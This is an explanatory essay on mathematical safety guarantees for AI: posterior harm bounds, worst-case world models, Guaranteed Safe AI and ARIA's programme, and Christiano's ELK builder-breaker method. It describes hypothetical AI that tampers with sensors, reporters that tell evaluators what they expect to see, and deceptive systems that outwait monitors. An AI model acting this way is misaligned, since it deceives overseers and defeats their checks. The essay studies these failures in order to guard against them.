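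The experiment also shows why a limit on the risk of each action is not a limit on the total risk. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps. If every action carries a 10% chance of death, the chance of dying within 25 steps is about 93%. A guardrail with a 10% threshold would allow all of these actions even if it estimated every risk correctly.

### A predictor trained to approximate the posterior

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over a rich class of theories, so a real guardrail would have to estimate it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyses a neural network trained to do this, under a prior that favours short descriptions. The network estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. Its training data record "this source claimed X" separately from "X is true", so that it doesn't just learn to repeat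 what people say. Training never rewards the network for the effects of its answers on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the network estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with staying silent.

The 2024 bound concerns harm under the true theory, but the 2026 argument measures harm by the exact posterior. A network counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail adds more risk than allowed, as calculated from the posterior. If the posterior underestimates a hazard, a network that copies it perfectly still counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and treat whether the posterior is adequate as a separate question.

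Their theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous network:

*P(dangerous) ≤ C × R*

R is the largest share of networks that are dangerous at any level of training loss, measured before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million. The argument depends on whether R and C are small, and neither can be computed directly in practice.

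R is expected to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 conversational turns for each. If each misjudgement independently had a 1% probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the theorem doesn't assume independence, and without it this figure could be badly misleading. A network that misunderstands one kind of manipulation might misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason, and the probability of all those errors could then be close to 1%.

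### If the true world is missing from the list

Both papers assume realizability, meaning that the true world is among the hypotheses under consideration. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show how a guardrail can fail without this assumption. Suppose heads means harm, and two theories with equal prior weights put the probability of heads at 75% and 25%, but the coin is actually fair. If 100 tosses give 45 heads, which is ordinary for a fair coin, the posterior favours the 25% theory by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. A guardrail with α = 0.01 then discards the 75% theory and reports a harm probability of at most 25%, half the true figure. More data don't solve the problem, because the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one false theory and the other.

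They point out that when the data are independent, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, judged by how well they predict the observations. This helps with prediction more than with safety. Both coin theories are equally close to the truth, and both are wrong about harm. A theory can also be closest overall because it predicts common events well, yet be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

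Another reply is to enlarge the class until it almost certainly contains the true theory. The 2026 paper allows theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code, which should cover every known scientific model. But a larger class usually leaves less prior weight for the true theory, so the guardrail must be more cautious to compensate. No practical system can consider every program, either. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any computable predictor can do infinitely worse than another that makes the opposite predictions and is about as fast to compute.

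A weaker assumption would be that some theory in the class is right about the harms that matter, even if it is wrong about much else. Bengio and colleagues list bounds based on such partial theories as an open problem. They compare these theories to the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong when they face a risky decision.

### Simplicity depends on the language

A program's length depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages the difference is at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator from one to the other. This difference hardly matters with unlimited data, but a safety bound has to work with the data available now. If the true theory is 100 bits longer in one language, its prior weight is about 10³⁰ times smaller, and α has to shrink by the same factor. Any prior is also a simplicity prior in some language, because a language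 can be chosen that gives short programs to whatever the prior favours.

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring length from an "information vantage point", which includes all the information a predictor can already look up. Writing out *Hamlet* takes many pages, but the words "text of Hamlet" are enough for someone with a copy. A theory is then simple if a short program can produce it using what is already available, including any programming language the predictor has access to.

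They prove that, up to a fixed constant, a rival can beat Solomonoff induction from this vantage point only to the extent that the rival's code contains extra information about the data. They also prove that no short program can reliably create such information, even with random numbers. This is a good reason to use everything one knows when choosing a prior. But the proofs show only that no available method would do much better, and the best available method could still be wrong about a disaster. A developer who can't justify choosing one language could also calculate the harm bound under a set of priors and act on the worst result.

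### Simplicity does not reveal what people want

A guardrail also needs a definition of harm. One idea is to base it on people's preferences, inferred from their behaviour by using simplicity to choose between explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this inference doesn't work without further assumptions.

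A person can be described by a reward function, which scores actions by what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may want money and misjudge the odds, or he may hate lottery tickets and always choose what he likes least. Watching him for longer doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same purchases.

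One might expect simplicity to rule out the strange explanation, but reversing both parts of an explanation takes only a few extra bits. If a planner p and a reward function R produce the behaviour, then so does a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, combined with the reward −R. Three other odd explanations are also close to the simplest possible:

- The person wants nothing and would behave this way under any reward function.
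- The person wants to perform exactly the actions they perform, and does so perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does the worst thing available.

The proof for these three is short. Any correct explanation determines the behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the odd explanations. In any reasonable programming language, each odd explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the explanation people would endorse is considerably longer, because it must contain details such as how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what someone will pay for chocolate or wine.

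If reversing an explanation takes 10 extra bits, the reversed version keeps about a thousandth of the original's weight, whatever the data. A guardrail that bounds harm with a small α would have to check actions against both versions. Almost anything good under one is bad under the other, so the guardrail would block nearly every action that matters to people.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such systems need "normative assumptions", for instance that people usually choose something close to what they want. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour, and interpreting them requires assuming that people roughly mean what they say.

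The theorem does not rule out the harm bounds, because their information about harm comes from elsewhere. The 2024 paper assumes a source of data about harm. In the 2026 paper, designers describe the harmful event in ordinary language, and the predictor maintains several interpretations of the description. Bengio and colleagues concede that a description that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Theirs does not need to be that robust, because it affects only the guardrail and the predictor is never trained to pursue it.

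Even with direct records of harm, the theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" make the same predictions as long as the recording works. This problem is related to telling an honest reporter from a dishonest one. If the recording fails, the data will favour the second theory. The 2024 paper's answer is to set α low enough to keep both theories and to count tampering with the records as harm, so that the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

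### Could someone manipulate the prior?

Paul Christiano and others have argued that the universal prior, which Solomonoff induction uses, might be open to manipulation. The prior includes every program, and some short programs simulate whole universes. Some of those universes might contain intelligent beings who work out that someone elsewhere is using Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. They could make their universe's output match that person's data until a crucial moment, then give a false prediction that serves their goals.

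Such a program need not be longer than the true theory. The true theory has to describe our laws of physics and single out, from everything in the universe, the sensor that produced the data. The simulated beings could find that sensor themselves by looking for sensors on which important decisions depend. Both programs fit the data until the crucial moment, so observations before then can't distinguish them. If the manipulative program were 10 bits shorter, it would have about a thousand times as much weight.

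The argument is speculative, and nobody has calculated how much weight such programs would have. A prior that also penalised long running times would give much less weight to programs that simulate entire universes. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect that under a broad prior, few theories contain the coordinated structure that serious harm requires. Their theorem covers networks that give a hidden malicious agent more weight than the posterior does, but not cases where the posterior itself gives such an agent too much weight. They also assume nobody has engineered the prior or the data to cause harm.

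Taking the highest plausible harm gives some protection here. Suppose a manipulative theory has 99% of the weight and predicts no harm, while the true theory has 1% and predicts harm with probability 0.9. The average probability of harm is 0.009, so a guardrail that uses the average would probably allow the action. A guardrail that takes the highest figure, with α at 0.01 or below, would still use 0.9. Manipulators could then only exaggerate harm and block safe actions, which is tolerable if doing nothing is safe.

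## Guarantees for the worst case within a stated set of world models

A guardrail that acts on the highest plausible harm uses its prior only to decide which theories are plausible. A developer can drop the prior by listing a set of world models and requiring the system to be safe in all of them. In the chemical plant example, the operators would have to plan for the theory that gives a 90% chance of an accident, however improbable they think that theory is.

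This suits situations where people know what could happen but not how likely it is. An engineer may know that a pump delivers between 90 and 110 litres a minute and have no reason to think 95 likelier than 105. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The guarantee becomes:

*For every world model w in the set W, the probability of B under w is at most δ.*

A larger set of world models W makes the guarantee stronger but harder to meet. Keeping W small doesn't always help, because for some sets of just two worlds, no method can meet the guarantee.

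### Traps

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B, and can earn one point per step. In the A-trap world, taking A once permanently ends all reward, while B is safe. In the B-trap world, the reverse is true. The agent doesn't know which world it is in.

If the agent starts with A with probability p, it loses everything with probability p in the A-trap world and 1 − p in the B-trap world. As with the models f and g, its best worst-case strategy is to flip a coin and fail half the time. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses such a pair of worlds to show that no algorithm is guaranteed to avoid traps in an arbitrary environment. A trap is a state from which the agent can never make up its loss, so the agent's regret grows in proportion to the time that remains.

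Unlike the breakfast histories, these two worlds are easy to learn. The set contains the true world, nothing is random, and a single action reveals which of the two it is. But the agent has to act before it can learn, and the action may be irreversible.

Most proofs about learning agents avoid this problem by assumption, and Kosoy describes two common ways of doing so. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either return the agent to its starting point after each one or don't count earlier disasters against it. Algorithms that achieve low regret in this weaker sense, over a broad enough class of environments, keep trying random actions. They therefore eventually enter every trap they encounter, which may be fine in a video game but not in surgery or on a spacecraft.

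### Safe actions and advisers

A known safe action restores the guarantee. If a third action, C, earns 0.4 points per step in both worlds and never leads to a trap, an agent that always takes C is safe in both, but it never learns which of A and B would have earned it a full point.

Kosoy's agent can do better because it can delegate a decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. If an adviser that never enters traps takes B, the agent knows that B is safe, and one delegation is enough in this example.

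The general theorem requires that, in every state, the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value and has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. The algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's habits. It picks a hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities, follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take that action. If one does, the action might lead to a trap, so the algorithm delegates to the adviser. It also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

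Over a horizon of T steps, the bound on total regret grows like T^(3/4) and the number of delegations like T^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the regret bound grows a thousandfold and the number of delegations only tenfold. Average regret per step therefore tends to zero, and the agent delegates less and less often.

The bound on average loss per step grows with the number of hypotheses N like N^(3/2), so it is much weaker for long lists. With a thousand hypotheses, and ignoring an unspecified constant, the bound stays above 1 until the horizon reaches at least 10¹⁸ steps. The agent can't lose more than one point per step, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. In rare cases, the algorithm may also discard the true hypothesis and then enter a trap, so the theorem shows only that falling into a trap is unlikely.

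Kosoy argues that prior knowledge isn't such a strong assumption, because people already have the knowledge needed for any task that a person can do. This is convincing for a surgical robot supervised by an experienced surgeon, but less so for an AI system whose actions lead to situations no human has faced, because perhaps nobody knows which actions are irreversible in those situations.

### Infra-Bayesianism

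Kosoy and Alexander Appel have also developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses don't describe the world completely. A Bayesian hypothesis gives every event one exact probability. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a whole set of probability distributions, and it doesn't say which of them is right. The agent chooses the policy whose worst expected value is highest:

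*choose the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all P in the set K, of E_P[U given π]*

Here K is the set of distributions and U is the agent's utility.

In the previous section's coin example, a Bayesian guardrail failed because the coin was fair and its only two theories put the probability of heads at 25% and 75%. If K instead contains every probability from 25% to 75%, it includes the fair coin. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that wins 3 points on heads and loses 2 on tails. The agent declines, because the bet's expected value is −0.75 if heads has a probability of 25%. It also declines the reverse bet, which wins 3 on tails and loses 2 on heads. But it accepts if it can take both bets on the same toss, because together they earn one point whichever side comes up. The rule applies to a policy as a whole, so the agent can be cautious without rejecting everything that contains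 a risk.

A set can also describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, "this heater never warms the tank by more than 3 degrees a minute" is an acceptable hypothesis even though it doesn't describe the weather. If the true distribution is anywhere in K, the policy's expected value is at least the worst case the agent calculated. An agent that doesn't know which of several sets contains the truth has to learn it, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) gives regret bounds for this kind of learning. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that such agents outperform ordinary reinforcement learning when judged by the worst case.

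This weakens realizability, since the agent only needs a set that contains the true world, not an exact description of it. But the guarantee can still fail if the true world is outside the set. For example, a bet that wins 4 on tails and loses 1 on heads has a lowest expected value of 0.25 within K, so the agent accepts it. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the agent loses an average of 0.5 per bet. Widening K to include every possible coin would prevent this, but the agent would then refuse any single bet that could lose.

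The rule also doesn't solve the problem of traps. In the two-trap example, a coin flip between A and B has an expected value of 0.5 points per step in both worlds, while the safe action C earns only 0.4. The rule therefore recommends the coin flip, which ends in disaster half the time. If C earned 0.6, the rule would recommend C. A designer can make the agent avoid traps by giving them a large negative value, but has to make a judgement about safety to decide how large, because it can't be derived mathematically.

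### What a Guaranteed Safe AI proof is relative to

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the worst-case idea to whole AI systems and call their approach Guaranteed Safe AI. It combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier provides a proof, or at least a quantitative bound, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier approves either the system or each of its outputs.

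Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to be a conservative overapproximation where feasible, meaning it allows everything the real environment can do and perhaps more. If no behaviour the model allows leads to harm, then no real behaviour does either, so the model doesn't have to be exact.

For example, a controller has to keep a tank of water below 50 °C. Under the model, the heater raises the temperature by at most 3 degrees a minute, the water never gets warmer while the heater is off, and the thermometer is wrong by at most half a degree. Once a minute, the controller reads the thermometer and switches the heater off if the reading is 46 or more. The heater therefore stays on after a reading only if the true temperature at that moment is below 46.5, so a tank that starts below that temperature never reaches 49.5. This argument covers infinitely many worlds, including ones in which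 the heater's strength changes from minute to minute.

If a fault lets the heater add 4 degrees in a minute, the tank can exceed 50 °C even though the proof is correct. The engineers could allow for rises of up to 10 degrees, but the controller would then have to switch the heater off at a reading of 39.5 °C. Widening the set always makes the controller less useful, and if the set is wide enough, the only safe controller is one that never turns the heater on.

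A proof of this kind supports a claim about the real world only if four further things are true:

- Everything the real environment can do that matters for the specification is something the world model allows.
- The specification excludes the harms that people care about.
- The system in use is the one the verifier checked.
- The proof checker works correctly.

The checker is the easiest of these to trust, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof. The other three are assumptions about the world, people's values and the physical machine.

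Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that the verifier has proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, this lower bound is about 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Keeping it at 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. The lowest level is no explicit model, followed by a trained black-box simulator. Higher levels include models that experts have fully audited, and then models proven to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. The top level needs no world model, because the specification holds in all possible worlds. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, because such a specification can concern only the system's own inputs and outputs,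 as with a proof that a program sorts lists correctly. It can't cover whether an output leads to someone getting hurt, because that depends on the world.

Physics alone wouldn't settle most questions about safety. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect theory of physics isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on what human cells are like. For many complex systems, developers would have to learn the model from data. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews research on learned models and warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish their safety, because errors in memory or planning, for example, can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that a verifier can analyse, and cites work in which researchers could measure the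 error of a simplified model.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody will get strong guarantees about AI in the physical world in the near term. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but their proof didn't cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

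The gap is larger in biology. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell with two billion atoms, choosing an unusually simple cell to make this possible. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would mean simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. Measuring the body's initial state would also be a huge task, since mapping a millionth of one human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly thinks that such proposals need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

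Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, argues that a model which puts a reliable upper limit on a variable may not need complete initial data or every microscopic process. The tank controller, for example, doesn't need the exact starting temperature, as long as it is below 46.5. Agustín Martínez Suñé adds that the proposal doesn't depend on a failure rate of 0%, because the specification can allow a stated probability of harm. Dickson's demand for complete simulation is therefore too strong, but developers still have to find limits that are true and tight enough to be useful.

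Ammann's example of a good approximation is the simulation used to train a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The simulation represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot trained in it learned to beat most humans. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error. The robot shows that rough models can produce good performance, but it is much harder to show that a model leaves out nothing dangerous. A commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that sound and informative overapproximations are feasible.

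Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are specified as a fixed list of genetic sequences, the proof doesn't need a model of the human body, but it doesn't cover a pathogen that isn't on the list. They also describe a more ambitious system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a bound. Dickson's objection is much stronger against that system.

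People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to describe each person by a set of possible behaviours and to require safety under all of them. This works well when the danger is physical. Designers of a self-driving car can assume that a pedestrian might run in any direction at up to some maximum speed, without any theory of what the pedestrian wants. But the method works badly when the AI affects the world mainly through what people decide to do after talking to it. The set of everything a reader might do with a chatbot's answer includes terrible things, so almost no answer passes. Excluding those reactions requires a theory of how people respond to persuasion. Another commenter on the same post asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, a question the proposal to use behaviour sets leaves open.

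Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that the most worrying scenarios assume an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an AI that wants to cause harm needs to predict the results of only one plan, and it can choose one whose results are easy to predict, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no human can audit.

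They also note that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then challenge them, although stating a belief doesn't make it more likely to be true.

A monitor can limit the damage from a wrong model. It checks whether what happens is something the model allows, and hands control to a simpler backup system if it isn't. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still rescue the system after the next couple of steps. Checking for traps only a few steps ahead is much easier than proving that a plan is safe for years. But monitoring only works if it detects the error in time. The A-trap and B-trap worlds look identical until the agent acts, so no monitor could warn it. A backup may also take over too late to stop a deceptive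 AI that waits for an opportunity.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could control important physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

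ARIA has since cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. Ammann, now programme director, writes in a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

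The first priority is cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA dropped a planned funding call for physical applications because, it said, AI had advanced faster than expected, disproving its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

Software is also where the world model is easiest to justify. The model can often be limited to the inputs a program may receive and what an attacker can do, without describing human bodies or minds. There is good evidence that proofs help here. In an earlier programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Such proofs used to take enormous expert effort, and ARIA is betting that AI will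 make them much easier to produce.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help much with modelling. Ammann is more optimistic about modelling, but recognises in the thesis that as AI takes over proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which humans still have to check. One strand of the programme therefore develops tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Another is about how an outsider can tell that a proof applies to the system actually in use. Dickson had raised this problem with the example of a DNA machine whose wiring might not match its proof.

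The wider ambition remains in the theoretical part of the programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes that part's goal as languages in which people can soundly overapproximate many domains. Kosoy's project on learning theory has closed, but several others continue. ARIA is also letting its projects on physical applications run to completion. One of them is building mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, based partly on interviews with more than 80 people who work in them.

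## Requiring that nobody can tell a plausible failure story

Anyone who relies on a prior or a set of world models has to write down in advance what the world might be like. In 2021, Paul Christiano described an approach that starts from the training method instead. A researcher proposes a way to train an AI system, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. If the researcher succeeds, they reject or repair the method, even if the story is unlikely to come true.

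### What counts as a plausible story

Christiano wants a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment, by which he means an AI deceiving its developers and resisting correction. The method must also be competitive, meaning that it costs only a little more than ordinary training and produces a system that is about as useful. Without this condition, even a method that produces a useless system would meet the standard. Developers in a race might also refuse a safe method that left them far behind.

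A story is plausible if it doesn't contradict anything people know about the world, even if it is improbable. To test a story, Christiano adds details until it either becomes convincing or proves implausible.

One of his examples is about imitative generalisation, a method that searches for a description of the world that people can understand and use to predict the data. In the failure story, the best description is a simulation of individual atoms. It includes an easy way to read the data off the simulated computer that stores them, but it doesn't identify which atoms make up a person. Adding that information would make the description longer without improving its predictions, so a method that selects for simple descriptions leaves it out. People could then predict the data very well and still not know whether anyone was in danger.

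When Christiano looked more closely, he found that this story was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But the problem returned when he replaced the atoms with something coarser that was still unfamiliar to people. He could find no contradiction in the revised story, so he went back to improving or replacing the method.

When every method seems to fail and the failure stories remain plausible, Christiano may adopt an assumption about the world that makes alignment possible, and discard any story that violates it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that an AI working for people can use the same strategies as an AI with other goals and gain as much lasting influence. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains that keeping people safe must then be fairly easy for an AI that is also acquiring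 resources, and that people must be content for AI systems to leave hard questions about values to future generations.

The assumption excludes stories in which well-behaved AI systems lose to ruthless ones because protecting people is too great a handicap. Critics have objected that people often misjudge what they need, so an AI that respects their judgement could fall behind one that doesn't. Christiano himself has described ways the assumption could fail. If a method passes only under this assumption, its guarantee therefore depends on a claim that is open to dispute.

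### The builder, the breaker and the SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano and his co-authors at ARC, presents the approach as a game. A builder proposes a training method. A breaker describes a case in which it might fail, including how the AI works inside. The builder says what the method ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes something harmful that it could produce instead. The builder may ask for more details and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If the builder can't show this, they need a new method.

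Their main example is the SmartVault, a building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. An AI predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, people judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system carries out the actions with the best-looking results. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a false picture, and the video would still look perfect.

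If the AI correctly predicts that a hacked camera will show a diamond, then some part of its calculations must represent the hacking. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is to train a system to report such facts. The builder first proposes adding a "reporter" that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

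The breaker supposes that both the AI and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, such as "the diamond is in the room" or "this wire carries a current", with probabilities for how each depends on others. The builder wants the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which looks up what the AI's network implies about the diamond and expresses it in human terms. The breaker's alternative is a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and answers with that.

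The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| Situation | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it after obvious tampering with the camera | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering that no person could detect | No | No | Yes |

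Like the models f and g, the two reporters give the same answers on all the training data but differ on an unseen input, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. If the system searches for actions that earn a good report, the human simulator also rewards it for tampering that people can't detect.

Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they reject the method because it might find the human simulator. The breaker wins this round without estimating how likely that is. They accept that a real network would reason much more messily than a Bayes net. But a network could reason like one at least some of the time, so the method has to work in that case "regardless of how likely that is". They would find it strange for a method to work on messy systems and fail on such a simple one. Success with Bayes nets would win the builder only one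 round, because the breaker could return with a more complicated case.

The example assumes that people never make mistakes in training. If they got 1% of the labels wrong in a predictable way, the human simulator would copy their mistakes and score 100%, while the direct translator would score 99%. Training would then favour the human simulator.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of both points. In their model, an evaluator rewards an AI for answers that the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every AI that performs optimally simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in training may still produce an AI that simulates the evaluator.

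This confirms the breaker's verdict on the opening proposal, but the result depends heavily on the condition about indifference. Real training methods have inductive biases, which could favour either reporter, and the theorem doesn't give the probability of either outcome. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine how a system computes its answers. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out one of the hardest parts of the problem.

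Researchers still use the distinction between the two reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model under many levels of oversight, in the hope that it will later answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it.

### A further round

The builder's next idea is to get correct labels for situations that would fool an observer. A trusted person operates the SmartVault and tries to trick the people watching. This operator then labels the data, since someone who has just hacked the camera knows the picture is false.

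Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer therefore gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

The breaker responds with a better simulator. This reporter still uses only human concepts, but reasons with them as well as it can, like a person who patiently checks all hundred flaws. It notices that the operator used flaw number 9, so it answers correctly. It misses tricks that the predictor fails to recognise, but the direct translator misses those too, so the two reporters again agree on all the training data.

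They differ when the AI finds an attack outside human knowledge. It might corrupt the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no physicist has discovered. The direct translator would report the tampering, but even perfect reasoning with human concepts would miss it.

The builder could use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. The breaker then points out that, for some kinds of knowledge, training a network may take far fewer resources than doing science. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might need far fewer resources to train than a system that could explain why each protein folds as it does. In that case the builder's method would no longer be competitive.

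Since better data don't settle the matter, the builder can try to favour the honest reporter directly, for instance by penalising complexity. This works only if the honest reporter (the direct translator) is simpler than the dishonest one (the human simulator). The direct translator needs only a dictionary between the AI's concepts and human ones, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary may have to grow as the AI's model of the world grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. With a large enough AI, the direct translator could be the more complex of the two, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

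Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computing time. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, and the direct translator can reuse that work, while the human simulator has to reason again from the video. The breaker answers that the human simulator's reasoning may take little computing time if the training questions are easy. Christiano and colleagues left open the possibility that a clever choice of harder questions would overcome this.

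### Reasons for such a strict standard

Christiano gives practical reasons for working this way. It is often quicker to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it usually behaves, and Christiano and colleagues say they can examine many methods on paper in the time it would take to implement one. They can also study very simple cases, because a good method should work in those too. A method that survives a wide range of stories also has a good chance of working on future AI systems, even if nobody knows what they will look like or how quickly they will arrive. Buck Shlegeris discusses reasons for worst-case thinking more generally in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*.

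The concern about future systems is the most serious. A method may work for AI at a human level and fail soon after AI surpasses that level, for instance because it relied on the AI being unable to outwit people. If progress is fast, developers may have little warning or time to find another method. Experiments on today's systems can't fully resolve this concern, because the danger comes from abilities those systems lack.

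In 2021, Christiano put the chance of finding a method that meets the standard at 25–50%. For ELK alone, he gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. He admitted that the larger estimate came from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", one being that problems in theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear account of why there isn't one. He therefore expected even failure to produce something useful, such as a simple case in which misalignment seems unavoidable.

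By 2024, ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in its ELK report, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. It still used the builder-breaker game, and it now works on estimating how often a model would fail catastrophically. The change doesn't show that the standard is unattainable, but it doesn't support the more optimistic forecasts either.

The no-free-lunch argument proves that every method fails in some logically possible world, so the standard would be impossible to meet if it covered all of them. Some people think it is impossible for a similar reason, but Christiano restricts it to plausible failure stories, which is meant to leave a problem that might have a solution. Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out a solution, because it covers only methods that judge an AI by its behaviour. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that a solution would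 probably have to use information about the reporter's internal workings.

### When nobody can think of a story

Failing to think of a failure story doesn't show that none exists. One colleague argued to Christiano that a safe method has to handle every plausible story, and that checking this would seem to require understanding how the AI behaves. Christiano replied that the distinction would hardly matter until someone had a method with no known failure story, which was still a long way off. At that point, he said, researchers would switch from looking for failure stories to looking for a good argument that none is possible. At best, he expected convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to break the method, rather than a literal proof of safety. He thought that experiments could still reveal problems nobody had anticipated.

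This is a sensible research plan, but it gives developers an awkward guarantee. A guarantee that covers only the stories people have found is easier to meet if they search carelessly, and nobody knows how to check one that covers every plausible story. The game is much better at showing that a method is unsafe than that it is safe. One consistent story refutes the claim that no plausible story exists, but the value of an unsuccessful search depends on who searched and how hard.

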